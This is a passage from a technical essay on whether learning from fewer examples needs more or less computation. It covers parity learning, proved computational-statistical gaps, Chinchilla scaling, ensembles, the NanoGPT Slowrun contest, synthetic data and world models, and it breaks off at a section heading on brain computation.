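An example in a prompt needs very little computation. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters, reading the roughly 20 tokens of the ◊ prompt takes 2N operations per token, or 2.8 × 10¹² in total. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens took 6ND, or about 5.9 × 10²³. The model would have to read some 200 billion such prompts before using as much computation as its training did. The other learners divide their costs in a similar way:

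| Learner | Earlier training | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Model of Chinchilla's size | 1.4 trillion tokens | 20 tokens in a prompt |
| TabPFN (2025) | 100 million artificial tables; two weeks on eight graphics cards | 2.8 seconds on average |
| VARC | 400,000 pairs of grids | 70 seconds of training on one graphics card |

Learning a new task takes little computation because most of the work was done in earlier training, which can serve any number of new tasks. But a prompt containing examples can require a lot of computation if people use it often. A model that reads 2,000 tokens of examples before each of a million questions processes two billion tokens of examples, unless the operator stores the intermediate results. Fine-tuning on the same examples, even with ten passes, would process 20,000 tokens in total.

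Patel objects that this arrangement works only for tasks close to the training data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years, and credits most of the progress to more and better data. He also explains why each new professional skill still takes so many examples from experts. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only solutions that the model sometimes finds by itself. If one attempt in a million succeeds, there is a 99.9% chance that 1,000 attempts at a task will all fail, leaving the model nothing to learn from. The experts' worked examples raise its chance of success enough for it to learn from its own attempts.

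This is compatible with quick learning from prompts. The ◊ operation combines multiplication and addition, which appear countless times in every language model's training data, so two examples are enough to pick out the right combination. A law firm's unwritten standards for a securities filing, by contrast, may hardly appear in public text. If the Bayesian account is right, a few examples will not help much with those standards, because the right rule has almost no prior probability.

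## In theory, does learning from fewer examples take less computation?

Learning from fewer examples takes less computation with the kernel methods that Vapnik uses. Such a method compares every training example with every other and then solves a system of n equations, where n is the number of examples. The standard way of solving the system takes about n³ operations, and LUSI's invariants add only one more equation per predicate. Meeting Vapnik's challenge on MNIST with such a method would cut the number of examples from 60,000 to 600 and the number of operations from about 2 × 10¹⁴ to about 2 × 10⁸, a million-fold reduction.

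This leaves out the computation needed to find the predicates. A program that had to solve the 600-example system again for each of a million candidates would use up the entire saving. Learning a prior from earlier data also takes computation. TabPFN's pretraining took two weeks on eight graphics cards. At 10¹³ operations a second per card, that is about 10²⁰ operations, nearly half a million times what the kernel method needs for 60,000 examples. Such a prior saves computation only if it is used for a great many tasks.

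The size of the saving also depends on the solver. *SVM Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro, 2008) compares several ways of training a support vector machine. With n examples, a simple solver takes about n³ operations for each round of improvement, but common solvers take about n² in total, so going from 60,000 examples to 600 reduces their computation by a factor of only 10,000. Another solver, Pegasos, adjusts a linear rule using one randomly chosen example at a time, and its guaranteed running time does not depend on n.

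A learner with 60,000 examples can also ignore most of them. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs via Convex Relaxation* (2012) points out that beyond some number of examples, throwing the excess away takes less work than processing it. So extra data never has to increase the computation needed for learning, and the million-fold saving comes from whatever makes 600 examples enough. With fewer examples and the same prior, a learner needs at least as much computation to reach a given level of performance.

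### Ten bits out of a thousand

Learning from fewer examples can take far more computation. Suppose each example is a row of 1,000 random bits, and the label is the parity of ten of them, which is 1 if an odd number of the ten are 1 and 0 otherwise. The learner knows all this except which ten bits determine the label.

There are 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten bits out of 1,000. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices, so after 100 examples the expected number of wrong choices left is 2.6 × 10²³ / 2¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten million. A hundred examples therefore almost certainly leave only the right choice. But a program that checked a billion choices a second would need about 8 million years to check them all.

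A faster program splits the ten bits into two groups of five. There are only 8 × 10¹² groups of five. For each one, the program computes the parity on all 100 examples and stores the results as a 100-bit string. It then looks for two groups whose strings combine to give the labels. This takes roughly 10¹³ steps, or a few hours at a billion steps per second, but storing the strings requires about 100 terabytes.

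With slightly over 1,000 examples, the search becomes unnecessary. Let wᵢ be 1 if bit i counts and 0 if it does not. Each example then gives a linear equation,

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ = y (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means that only whether the sum is odd or even matters. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method of adding and subtracting equations until each unknown stands alone, solves the system in about 1,000³ = 10⁹ operations. With 1,020 examples, the chance that the equations leave more than one solution is about one in a million. Ten times as much data has made the problem about 10,000 times cheaper than the clever search and 10¹⁴ times cheaper than the naive one.

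Elimination doesn't use the fact that only ten bits count. Given 100 examples, it would leave at least 2⁹⁰⁰ solutions, and almost certainly only one of them has exactly ten 1s. Knowing that there are ten reduces the data needed by nine-tenths, but every known way to use that knowledge requires a long search.

The shortcut also fails when some labels are wrong. If one label in ten is wrong, the chance that 1,000 examples contain no error is about 10⁻⁴⁶, and solving equations that contain errors gives a useless answer. Searching still works, but it needs somewhat more examples. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reports that computer scientists widely believe no method that tolerates such errors is much better than trying all the subsets. If they are right, more data would no longer greatly reduce the computation needed.

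### How extra examples save work

Parity is an extreme case, but support vector machines show a milder form of the same effect. Part of a trained rule's error comes from having limited data and part from stopping the training early. If the data are barely sufficient for the target, the first part uses up nearly the whole allowance, and the machine has to find the best boundary almost exactly. With more data it can stop sooner. In Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro's analysis of Pegasos, the running time is proportional to

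1 / (1 − √(m₀/m))²,

where m is the number of examples available and m₀ is the smallest number that can reach the target. With 21% more than the minimum, training takes 121 times as long as with unlimited data. With 44% more it takes 36 times as long, and with four times the minimum, only four times as long. In their tests on two large datasets, 10 to 20% more examples near the minimum made training about five times faster. The result needs no unproven assumption, but it is an upper bound for one method, so a different method might be just as fast with less data.

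Extra data can also let a learner replace a hard search with an easy one. In *Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer (2012) explain this with an example from Pitt and Valiant. Suppose a hospital admits a patient if any of three conditions holds, each a combination of yes-or-no findings such as "fever, cough and no rash". Finding three conditions that fit the hospital's records is hard. But any such rule is equivalent to a list of requirements, each involving only three findings. For example, "(fever and cough) or rash or fainting" means the same as "(fever or rash or fainting) and (cough or rash or fainting)".

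With 100 findings there are at most 8 million such requirements. A program can start with all of them and delete each one that some admitted patient fails, which takes little time. But the program is now choosing from a much larger set of rules, so the number of examples it needs grows with the cube of the number of findings rather than in proportion to it. With 100 findings, it needs about 10,000 times as many examples, ignoring constants.

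This method makes the search easier by widening the admissible set, the opposite of Vapnik's approach, which narrows the set so that fewer examples are enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ruled out a third method that is fast and needs only the smaller number of examples.

### Gaps that researchers have proved

To show that a fast learner must use more data, researchers have to assume that some other problem is hard. A fast learner is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

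In *Computational Sample Complexity*, Decatur, Goldreich and Ron (1997) used the title phrase to mean the number of examples a fast learner needs. They built learning problems around a secret key. Most examples show the output of a scrambling function that depends on the key, and a few reveal small pieces of the key itself. A learner with unlimited time can try every key until one fits the outputs, but a fast learner has to collect the pieces, which may be so rare that it needs far more examples. In *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning*, Servedio proved that a similar gap exists for decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules.

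Gaps also occur in problems that nobody designed to show them. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, study how to test whether a few of many measurements vary together. With 10,000 gene measurements per patient and a pattern involving 50 genes, the best test has to check about 10¹³⁵ groups of genes. A fast test exists but needs about 50 times as many patients to detect a pattern of the same strength. *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (2014) extends the result from detecting such a pattern to estimating it. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, prove a gap for linear rules applied to inputs that are mostly zeros.

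All these results assume that certain problems are hard on typical, randomly chosen cases. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) makes only the weaker assumption that certain problems are hard in the worst case. In its learning problem, each useful example contains a complete logic puzzle and one bit of the puzzle's encoded solution. A learner that can solve the puzzle needs just one such example, while a fast learner needs enough of them to see most of the solution.

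In the table, n is the number of inputs and ε is the tolerated error. The table omits constants. For Berthet and Rigollet, d is the number of measurements, k is the number of measurements in the pattern, and θ is the pattern's strength.

| Result | Enough with unlimited time | For a fast learner | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decatur and colleagues | n²/ε | n²/ε times any chosen power of n | One-way functions exist |
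| *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* | A fixed number | Almost n | One-way permutations exist |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | 1/ε² | More than log n; n/ε² is enough | One-way permutations exist |
| Daniely and colleagues | n/ε² | More than n/ε²; about n²/ε² is enough | Proving random logic formulas unsolvable is hard |
| Berthet and Rigollet | k log d/θ² | k² log d/θ² | Finding a planted clique is hard |
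| Blanc and colleagues | A fixed number | More than log n; n is enough | No fast randomised method solves all NP problems |

A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A one-way permutation is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. A planted clique is a group of people who all know each other, hidden in a network where every other pair of people know each other with probability one half. NP problems, such as Sudoku, are those whose solutions are quick to check.

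Blanc and colleagues also proved a sharper version, in which any learner with fewer than a certain fraction of n examples needs exponential time. Their proof assumes a form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models found an algorithm in October 2026 that is faster than this hypothesis allows, so the proof no longer supports the sharper version. The results in the table still stand, because a method can be faster than exponential and still slower than any polynomial.

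The assumptions in the table remain unproved, and all of them would be false if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Blanc and colleagues point out that a computer could then quickly learn nearly every commonly studied set of rules from about as few examples as its VC dimension allows. Modern encryption would also fail, which is why *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes bank transactions and nuclear secrets as at risk. Whether P = NP was still an open question in late November 2026. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts lowering his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October result, then raising it to 96% when AI systems proved a related conjecture.

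### Width, time and luck in neural networks

Neural networks that learn parity by gradient descent cannot use the shortcut that Gaussian elimination provides. Each parameter update depends on averages over the examples, as Vapnik's invariants do, and for parity almost all such averages are uninformative. A predicate that uses nine of the ten relevant bits has the same expected average as it would with random labels, so the average doesn't indicate that the predicate is nearly correct.

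Edelman and colleagues turned this into a bound on four resources. For a network to learn the parity of k out of n bits, roughly the following must hold:

parameters × updates × examples ≥ ½ × (ways to choose k of n bits) × (chance of success)

The bound allows for worst-case errors in the updates, about as large as those from estimating averages on a limited sample. For ten bits out of 1,000 and a success rate near 100%, the right-hand side is 1.3 × 10²³. If every update uses all the examples, the training compute is about six times the product on the left, or at least 8 × 10²³ operations. That is more than it took to train Chinchilla, for a problem that elimination solves in 10⁹ operations. For a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousandth of the product is enough.

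The developer can choose how to divide this computation between network width and the number of examples. Edelman and colleagues analysed networks in which each neuron starts out connected to s randomly chosen inputs. A neuron whose inputs happen to include all the relevant bits can identify them from relatively few examples, and a wider network contains more of these neurons. With k relevant bits, halving s requires 2ᵏ times as many neurons but only about 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ as many examples. For ten relevant bits, the network needs to be 1,024 times as wide but needs only about 1/512 as many examples. The number of updates stays the same, so the total computation roughly doubles.

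In about 200,000 training runs, the researchers varied the networks' width from 10 to 100,000 neurons and the number of examples from 100 to a million. Wider networks succeeded more often and with fewer examples, contrary to what VC theory suggests. When the data were barely sufficient, training took many more updates. But in some narrow networks, more data made success less likely. Wide networks also tended to do better on small samples from 16 real tables of data, in some cases beating random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

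### The limit of learning from little data

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a learner that makes nearly the best possible use of data. It gives every computer program a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. It then combines the predictions of the programs that fit the data so far, according to their weights.

If the true rule is a program of L bits, this learner makes at most L mistakes, however many predictions it makes. A mistake here means giving the correct answer a probability below one half. Each mistake at least halves the combined weight of the programs that still fit the data. The true program always fits, so this weight can never fall below 2⁻ᴸ. In the parity problem, specifying which ten bits matter takes about 78 bits of code. If the rest of the program takes 200 bits, the learner makes at most about 278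 mistakes, even without being told that the problem involves parity.

No computer can carry out this procedure, which is called Solomonoff induction. The learner would need to know which programs produce the observed data, but some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. Setting a time limit makes the procedure computable but hardly practical, since there are about 5 × 10⁸³ programs of 278 bits. Each additional bit in the true rule adds at most one mistake but doubles the number of programs to try. Parity is similar, because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, while the naive search grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

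### Priors that save both

These results do not show that learning from fewer examples always takes more computation. Most of the proofs concern problems built to be hard to search, and a better prior can remove the difficulty. If the learner knows that the ten relevant bits are next to each other, there are only 991 candidates instead of 2.6 × 10²³. Twenty examples will almost certainly single out the right one, and a program can check every candidate in well under a million operations. This prior therefore reduces the computation as well as the data, while knowing only that there are ten relevant bits reduces the data but leaves an enormous search.

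Convolution has a similar advantage. A layer that connects every pixel of a 28 × 28 image to every position in an output of the same size has 614,656 weights to learn and multiplies by each of them once per image. A convolution with a 3 × 3 filter has nine weights and needs about 7,000 multiplications per image, about a ninetieth as many.

Natural problems also tend to provide partial clues, which parity does not. A patch of fur makes it more likely that a photograph shows a cat, even before the learner has recognised the ears. If each of ten relevant bits, taken alone, agreed with the label 60% of the time, a program could find them one by one by counting agreements. This would take about 2,000 examples and 2 million operations, and a few wrong labels would do little harm. Edelman and colleagues cite 2023 work by Abbe and colleagues suggesting that a network's training time depends on the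 largest number of inputs it has to discover at once, without such clues.

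## Can extra computation make up for missing data?

In theory, a learner with barely enough data can face an enormous search that more data would make unnecessary. Developers of language models have a practical reason to ask how much computation it takes to learn from less data, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives growth rates of fourfold a year for pretraining compute and 3% a year for web text. Developers can use the extra computing power to train larger models, go over the same text again, train several models on it or generate artificial data.

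### How much text could a larger model save?

The Chinchilla researchers trained several hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. The formula divides the loss into three parts:

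- E would remain even for an endlessly large model with unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having a limited amount of text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found mistakes in the original fit (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). The program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, and the original paper rounded them too much. With the corrected constants, the model's limited size adds about 0.08 to Chinchilla's loss and its limited training text adds nearly as much, on top of the 1.82 that no model could avoid. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) still confirms Chinchilla's advice on how to balance size and text.

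Since compute is 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. At the best choice, shifting a little compute from one to the other leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The loss from limited size is therefore b/a times the loss from limited text. Endless parameters would remove the first of these. The second could then grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the total returned to its old level, so the developer could reduce the text by a factor of

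(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The original exponents, 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b, give a factor of 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. With the corrected exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, the factor is about 7.

The same formula gives the price of more modest increases. These figures use the original exponents and start from the best balance of size and text:

| Increase in parameters | Reduction in text | Increase in training compute |
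|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 17 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times | 140 times |
| No limit | 8.5 times | No limit |

The first reductions in data require little extra computation for training, although a larger model also takes more computation to run. After that, the developer must use more and more computation to save very little data.

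### Is the brain just a very large network?

By the formula, the brain's size, which some people use to explain human learning, would account for only a small part of the gap between machine and human data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the brain at about 100 trillion synapses and frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. That would reduce the text needed by a factor of about 4.5, and even an infinitely large brain would reduce it by a factor of only 8.5. In the earlier comparison, machines used at least 50,000 times as much data as humans.

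Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. He adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result, but this is true only if the exponents stay near a third. If both were 0.1, unlimited parameters would reduce the text needed by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Both fits have much larger exponents.

The Chinchilla formula adds the loss from limited size to the loss from limited text, which implies that more text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which size and text interact, and it mostly fits better. On one collection of training runs, its error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. The factor of 8.5 is therefore a rough estimate, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for size alone to explain the gap.

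Byrnes grants that the picture of the brain as a language model with 100 trillion parameters "hangs together", but he rejects it because the brain differs from language models in so many other ways. For example, the brain keeps learning throughout life, and its circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers.

### Going over the same text again

The formula assumes that a model sees each token once. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that making up to four passes over the same text works nearly as well as spending the same compute on fresh text. A developer can therefore train on as little as a quarter of the text with little loss.

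After that, each pass helps less, and eventually more passes do harm because the model overfits. Lovelace and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for overfitting to the formula. The penalty grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks with the amount of text. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) applied the new formula to 100 million tokens. By this formula, the best achievable loss falls until training uses between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations, and then rises.

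Baron and colleagues trace the problem partly to weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. The earlier recipe kept weight decay fixed, but larger models and more passes over the data need it to be stronger. When the researchers adjusted weight decay and the learning rate to the size of each run, the loss at 10¹⁹ operations fell from 3.35 to 3.27. The run used no more computation, although finding the right settings took many smaller trial runs.

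### Training several models on the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do when trained on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. Their baseline was a standard recipe with the best number of passes over the data and the best number of parameters. They first raised the weight decay to about 30 times the usual value, which let larger models improve steadily instead of overfitting. Then they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

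An ensemble helps because each model makes partly different mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a single network tends to learn only one of several useful clues, while separately trained networks learn different ones. At a large enough total size, several small models did better than one large model.

| Method | Reduction in data | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly regularised model with 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times | Trained |
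| One such model of unlimited size | 2.29 times | Extrapolated |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times | Trained |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 5.17 times | Extrapolated |

The often-quoted factor of 5.17 therefore applies to an ensemble that nobody could build. Unlimited model size alone gives a smaller gain here than the factor of 8.5 from the Chinchilla formula, partly because the baseline already trains on the same text several times.

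The compute for the five models can be estimated from their settings. Kim and colleagues found that eight passes suit a single model of this size and that members of an ensemble should get twice as many. Training would then take

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁸) × 16 × 5 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations

The standard recipe would need about 750 million tokens to match the ensemble. At 200 million tokens, it worked best with 600 million parameters and four passes over the text. Using the same settings with 750 million tokens would take 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a twelfth as many as the ensemble. If a model with 1.4 billion parameters worked better on the larger amount of text, the ensemble would take about five times as much compute as the standard recipe, instead of twelve times.

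Running an ensemble also takes a lot of computation, because every member has to process every token. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models, with 300 million parameters each, write new text. They then trained one new model, the size of one member, on that text and the original text together. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model and needed an eighth of the computation to run. Even a new model that learned from just one model of its own size did better than that model.

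In another experiment, Kim and colleagues took a model pretrained by others and trained it further on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one model trained on all 73 billion averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. But more than half of the ensemble's gain over an ordinary run on 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeated passes over the data. The run on 73 billion tokens used neither, so tuning it better would probably reduce the ensemble's advantage.

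Kim and colleagues' curves suggest that ensembles would reduce the text needed by the same proportion at any scale, but their largest test used 1.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Chinchilla's data. Baron and colleagues offer a rule for when a second model becomes the best use of extra compute. For 100 million tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 7,000 times the compute needed to train a model with one parameter per 20 tokens on that text once. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the rule gives 1.7 × 10²⁷, nearly 3,000 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. The rule was tested on at most 400 million tokens, so this is a large extrapolation, but it suggests that developers should turn to ensembles only after exhausting methods that need less compute.

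### A contest with unlimited computing power

The research group Q Labs runs a contest, NanoGPT Slowrun, in which everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text and the lowest loss wins. That is close to the text limit in the main BabyLM track. In March, Q Labs (2026) announced in *NanoGPT Slowrun* that ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens.

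The contest also has tracks with time limits, so its record tables show how much more computation better results take. The table below lists the best results from April and May 2026, with computing time given in hours on one H100, a graphics card for AI. The third column is an estimate from a reference curve of ordinary models trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens. For the last column, the ordinary model is assumed to take 30 seconds on eight cards for every 100 million tokens, roughly Q Labs' figure for its small baseline. The table also includes the March ensemble for comparison.

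| H100 hours | Loss | Ordinary model would need | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.332 | 440 million tokens | 7 times |
| 8 | 3.195 | 610 million tokens | 20 times |
| 16 | 3.144 | 750 million tokens | 30 times |
| 700 (March) | 3.045 | 1 billion tokens | 1,000 times |
| 2,200 | 3.001 | 1.2 billion tokens | 2,700 times |

The figures in the last column are too high if the ordinary model has to be larger to make good use of more text. With an ordinary model ten times the size, the March result would have taken 100 times as much compute instead of 1,000. The trend does not depend on this assumption, though, because going from a sixfold to a twelvefold saving in text took about 275 times as many hours.

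By June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) had brought the loss down to 2.987. An ordinary model would need nearly 1.3 billion tokens to reach that loss. The five training runs made a total of 960 passes over the 100 million tokens of text, so the models processed 96 billion tokens. During each run, the program saves a copy of the model after every two passes. It trains each new copy partly to imitate the previous one, then combines the copies, giving more weight to those that improve the combined predictions on a small sample of text not used for training. Mandal and colleagues took the idea of combining models from Solomonoff induction, which combines many explanations of the same data.

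Their method also reduced the computation needed to achieve the savings. It took 56 passes to match eight separately trained models that had made 256 passes between them. Each pass takes more computation, because the text goes through a third of the model's layers five times and the previous copy of the model has to process it too. Allowing for both, the method probably needs about two and a half times fewer operations, although it makes 4.6 times fewer passes.

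The contest's 13-fold data saving exceeds the 8.5-fold limit for a model with infinitely many parameters, so repetition and ensembles can save more data than model size alone. But even with that saving, a model trained on as many words as a child encounters would still be thousands of times short of a frontier model's training data.

### Artificial text

Another way to stretch a fixed collection of text is to have a model write more. Yang and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025, called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. The LessWrong essay on sample efficiency describes three steps:

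1. Find pairs of similar documents in the collection.
2. Train a model to write the second document of a pair after reading the first.
3. Apply that model to the whole collection and add the new documents to the training text.

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model how the words within a document are related. This method also uses relations between documents, such as two articles that explain the same idea to different readers. Yang and colleagues tested it on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The models did better than ones trained repeatedly on the original text. Their question-answering scores improved by up to about 60% of what 20 times as much unique text would have added.

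The comparison kept the number of training tokens equal, so it left out the computation needed to produce the documents. If the model writing the documents and the model training on them each have N parameters, writing a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N. Writing therefore adds about a third to the computation for each artificial token. Training the writing model and searching for the pairs add more.

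### Practising on patterns

Artificial data need not resemble language. Lee and colleagues (2026) began by training language models on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step. At each step, the same rule determines every cell's next value based on its neighbours. The rule is a small neural network with random parameters. It differs from sequence to sequence, so the model has to infer it from the earlier grids to predict the next one. The researchers used file compression to discard sequences that were too regular or too chaotic.

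Training first on about 160 million tokens of these patterns, then on ordinary text, reduced perplexity by up to about 6%. The models also reached a given level of performance 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and did better than models that had started with ten times as much web text. This suggested that brief training in finding rules could reduce the data and compute a model needs, which was also the aim of practice on invented languages.

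In October, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, where practice on patterns reduced perplexity by 5.4%. Most of the effect disappeared when they changed the range of the random numbers that represent tokens at the start of training. This change alone improved the model without practice by 9.0%, and the models with and without practice became indistinguishable.

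In a comparison at equal compute, with 100 million tokens of text and 10¹⁸ operations, spending any of the compute on artificial patterns gave worse predictions than spending it all on further passes over the text. A model with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens of training did not benefit from the patterns either. When training on the patterns came on top of the normal training instead of replacing part of it, it still helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not with a billion.

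One possible reason is that the models soon forgot what they had practised. Their predictions of the patterns began to worsen as soon as training switched to ordinary text. Mixing in the patterns throughout training prevented this but did not clearly improve the models' language. A few benchmark scores did rise at the smallest budgets. Stern and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters. On the evidence so far, practice on patterns can replace a little text when text is very scarce, but it takes extra compute.

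### Learning in imagination

When a program learns by acting, it can save real experience by practising inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an action. EfficientZero V2 (2024) learns Atari games this way:

1. It plays, and learns from the results to predict how its actions change the game and the score.
2. Before each move, it picks several possible actions, simulates them, and concentrates on the most promising ones.
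3. It goes back over stored experience with its improved model to work out better moves than the ones it made at the time.

The program gets 100,000 moves per game. Each move lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so the total is a little under two hours of play. Earlier programs such as DQN took hundreds of hours. Researchers scale the scores so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 across 26 games, with a median of 1.29.

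A few very high scores raise that average, and the program did worse than people on 11 of the 26 games. According to the essay, such programs struggle with long games where rewards are rare and the player has to explore. A world model can help the program learn more from the experience it has had, but it does not supply the priors that people bring to a new game.

The two hours also exclude the moves the program simulates. If it simulated 16 moves before each real one, 100,000 real moves would come with 1.6 million simulated ones, and going over old experience would add many more. The program needs fewer trials but does much more computation on each.

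Dreamer 4 (2025), a program that plays Minecraft, separates the two kinds of experience completely. It learned a simulator of the game from 2,500 hours of video of people playing, with a record of their mouse and keyboard actions. It then practised entirely inside the simulator. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of decisions in a row, and Dreamer 4 was the first program to do it without having played the real game. It did much better than earlier programs that learned by imitation from 100 times as much data. In another test, the simulator learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the mouse and keyboard record.

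Dreamer 4 had no real interactions of its own, but it trained on more than a year's worth of full-time play by other people. That play counts as "samples" if the aim is to collect less data, but not if the aim is to avoid risky trials.

Byrnes thinks comparisons between machines and people should count imagined experience. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, played about 40 million games against itself. Even if only 100 had been real and the rest imagined, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. A person who plays chess in their head is not paying attention to anything else, so imagination takes time away from real experience. One reader suggested that people might run such simulations unconsciously and far faster than real life. Byrnes finds this implausible, and if he is right, imagined practice cannot explain much of the human advantage.

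Language models have made little use of world models so far. The essay points out that AI companies concentrate on tasks such as programming, where running the real system takes less computation than simulating it with a large network. Learned simulators make more sense for robots, since every real trial takes time and can break something.

### Which methods save both?

Most of these methods use more compute to reduce the amount of data needed. The table compares each with an ordinary run on the larger amount of data. For larger models, the figures come from the Chinchilla formula.

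| Method | Reduction in data | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the text | Nearly 4 times | About the same |
| 20 times as many parameters | 4.5 times | 4.4 times as much |
| Kim and colleagues' five models | 3.75 times | 5 to 12 times as much |
| Slowrun, one hour on eight cards | 6 times | About 20 times as much |
| Slowrun, longest run in April | 12 times | Up to 2,700 times as much |
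| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Not measured as a factor | More |
| World models | Hundreds of hours of play to two | Much more per real move |

Better settings and designs save both data and compute. The first entry in Slowrun's one-hour track took 47 minutes and reached a loss of 3.402. Two months later, a 15-minute run on the same text reached 3.332. Contestants had found that it helps to reshuffle the text before every pass, connect early layers directly to late ones, and average a model's parameters over the last part of training. A developer can use such improvements to train with less text, less compute or somewhat less of both. Built-in knowledge that suits the problem, such as convolution for images, has the same advantage.

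Q Labs concedes that contests for the fastest training had already improved data efficiency, since a model that needs less text also finishes training sooner. But those contests rule out methods that use more compute to save text.

The essay predicts that improvements that save both data and compute will run out, and that every further saving in data will then require more compute. Its main example of such an improvement was practice on cellular automata, which has since failed the equal-compute test. But results on the one-hour track were still improving in late April, and companies with plenty of text have had little reason to look for ways to use less of it.

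## Would a sample-efficient method let a capable system be trained on little hardware?

A method that needs less data also needs less compute, unless it does so much more work on each token that the saving disappears. Training compute is 6ND. Suppose a new method makes each token worth k ordinary tokens and costs nothing extra. A model of the same size then reaches the same loss with D/k tokens, so the compute falls k-fold. In the Chinchilla formula, kD simply takes the place of D, so the best model size for a given loss stays the same. If the method also does m times as much computation per token, then

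new compute = (m/k) × old compute

and the developer breaks even when m = k.

Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and used about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. With k = 100, it would have needed 14 billion tokens. If each token took 10 times as much computation (m = 10), training would take 5.9 × 10²² operations, a tenth of the original. If each took 1,000 times as much, training would take 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times the original. The Slowrun ensemble from March had a k of 10 and an m of about 10,000, which makes its total computation about 1,000 times greater.

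The same rule gives an estimate of how much computing human sample efficiency could save. If a training run takes 10²⁶ operations on 10 trillion tokens, a method that needed only a person's 200 million tokens would have a k of 50,000. With m = 1, the run would shrink to 2 × 10²¹ operations. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second and could finish in nine months, if the model fitted in its memory. With m = 1,000, it would take about 760 years. Whether a sample-efficient method could run on little hardware therefore depends mostly on m, which nobody can measure because no machine has human sample efficiency.

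### How much computing does a brain do?

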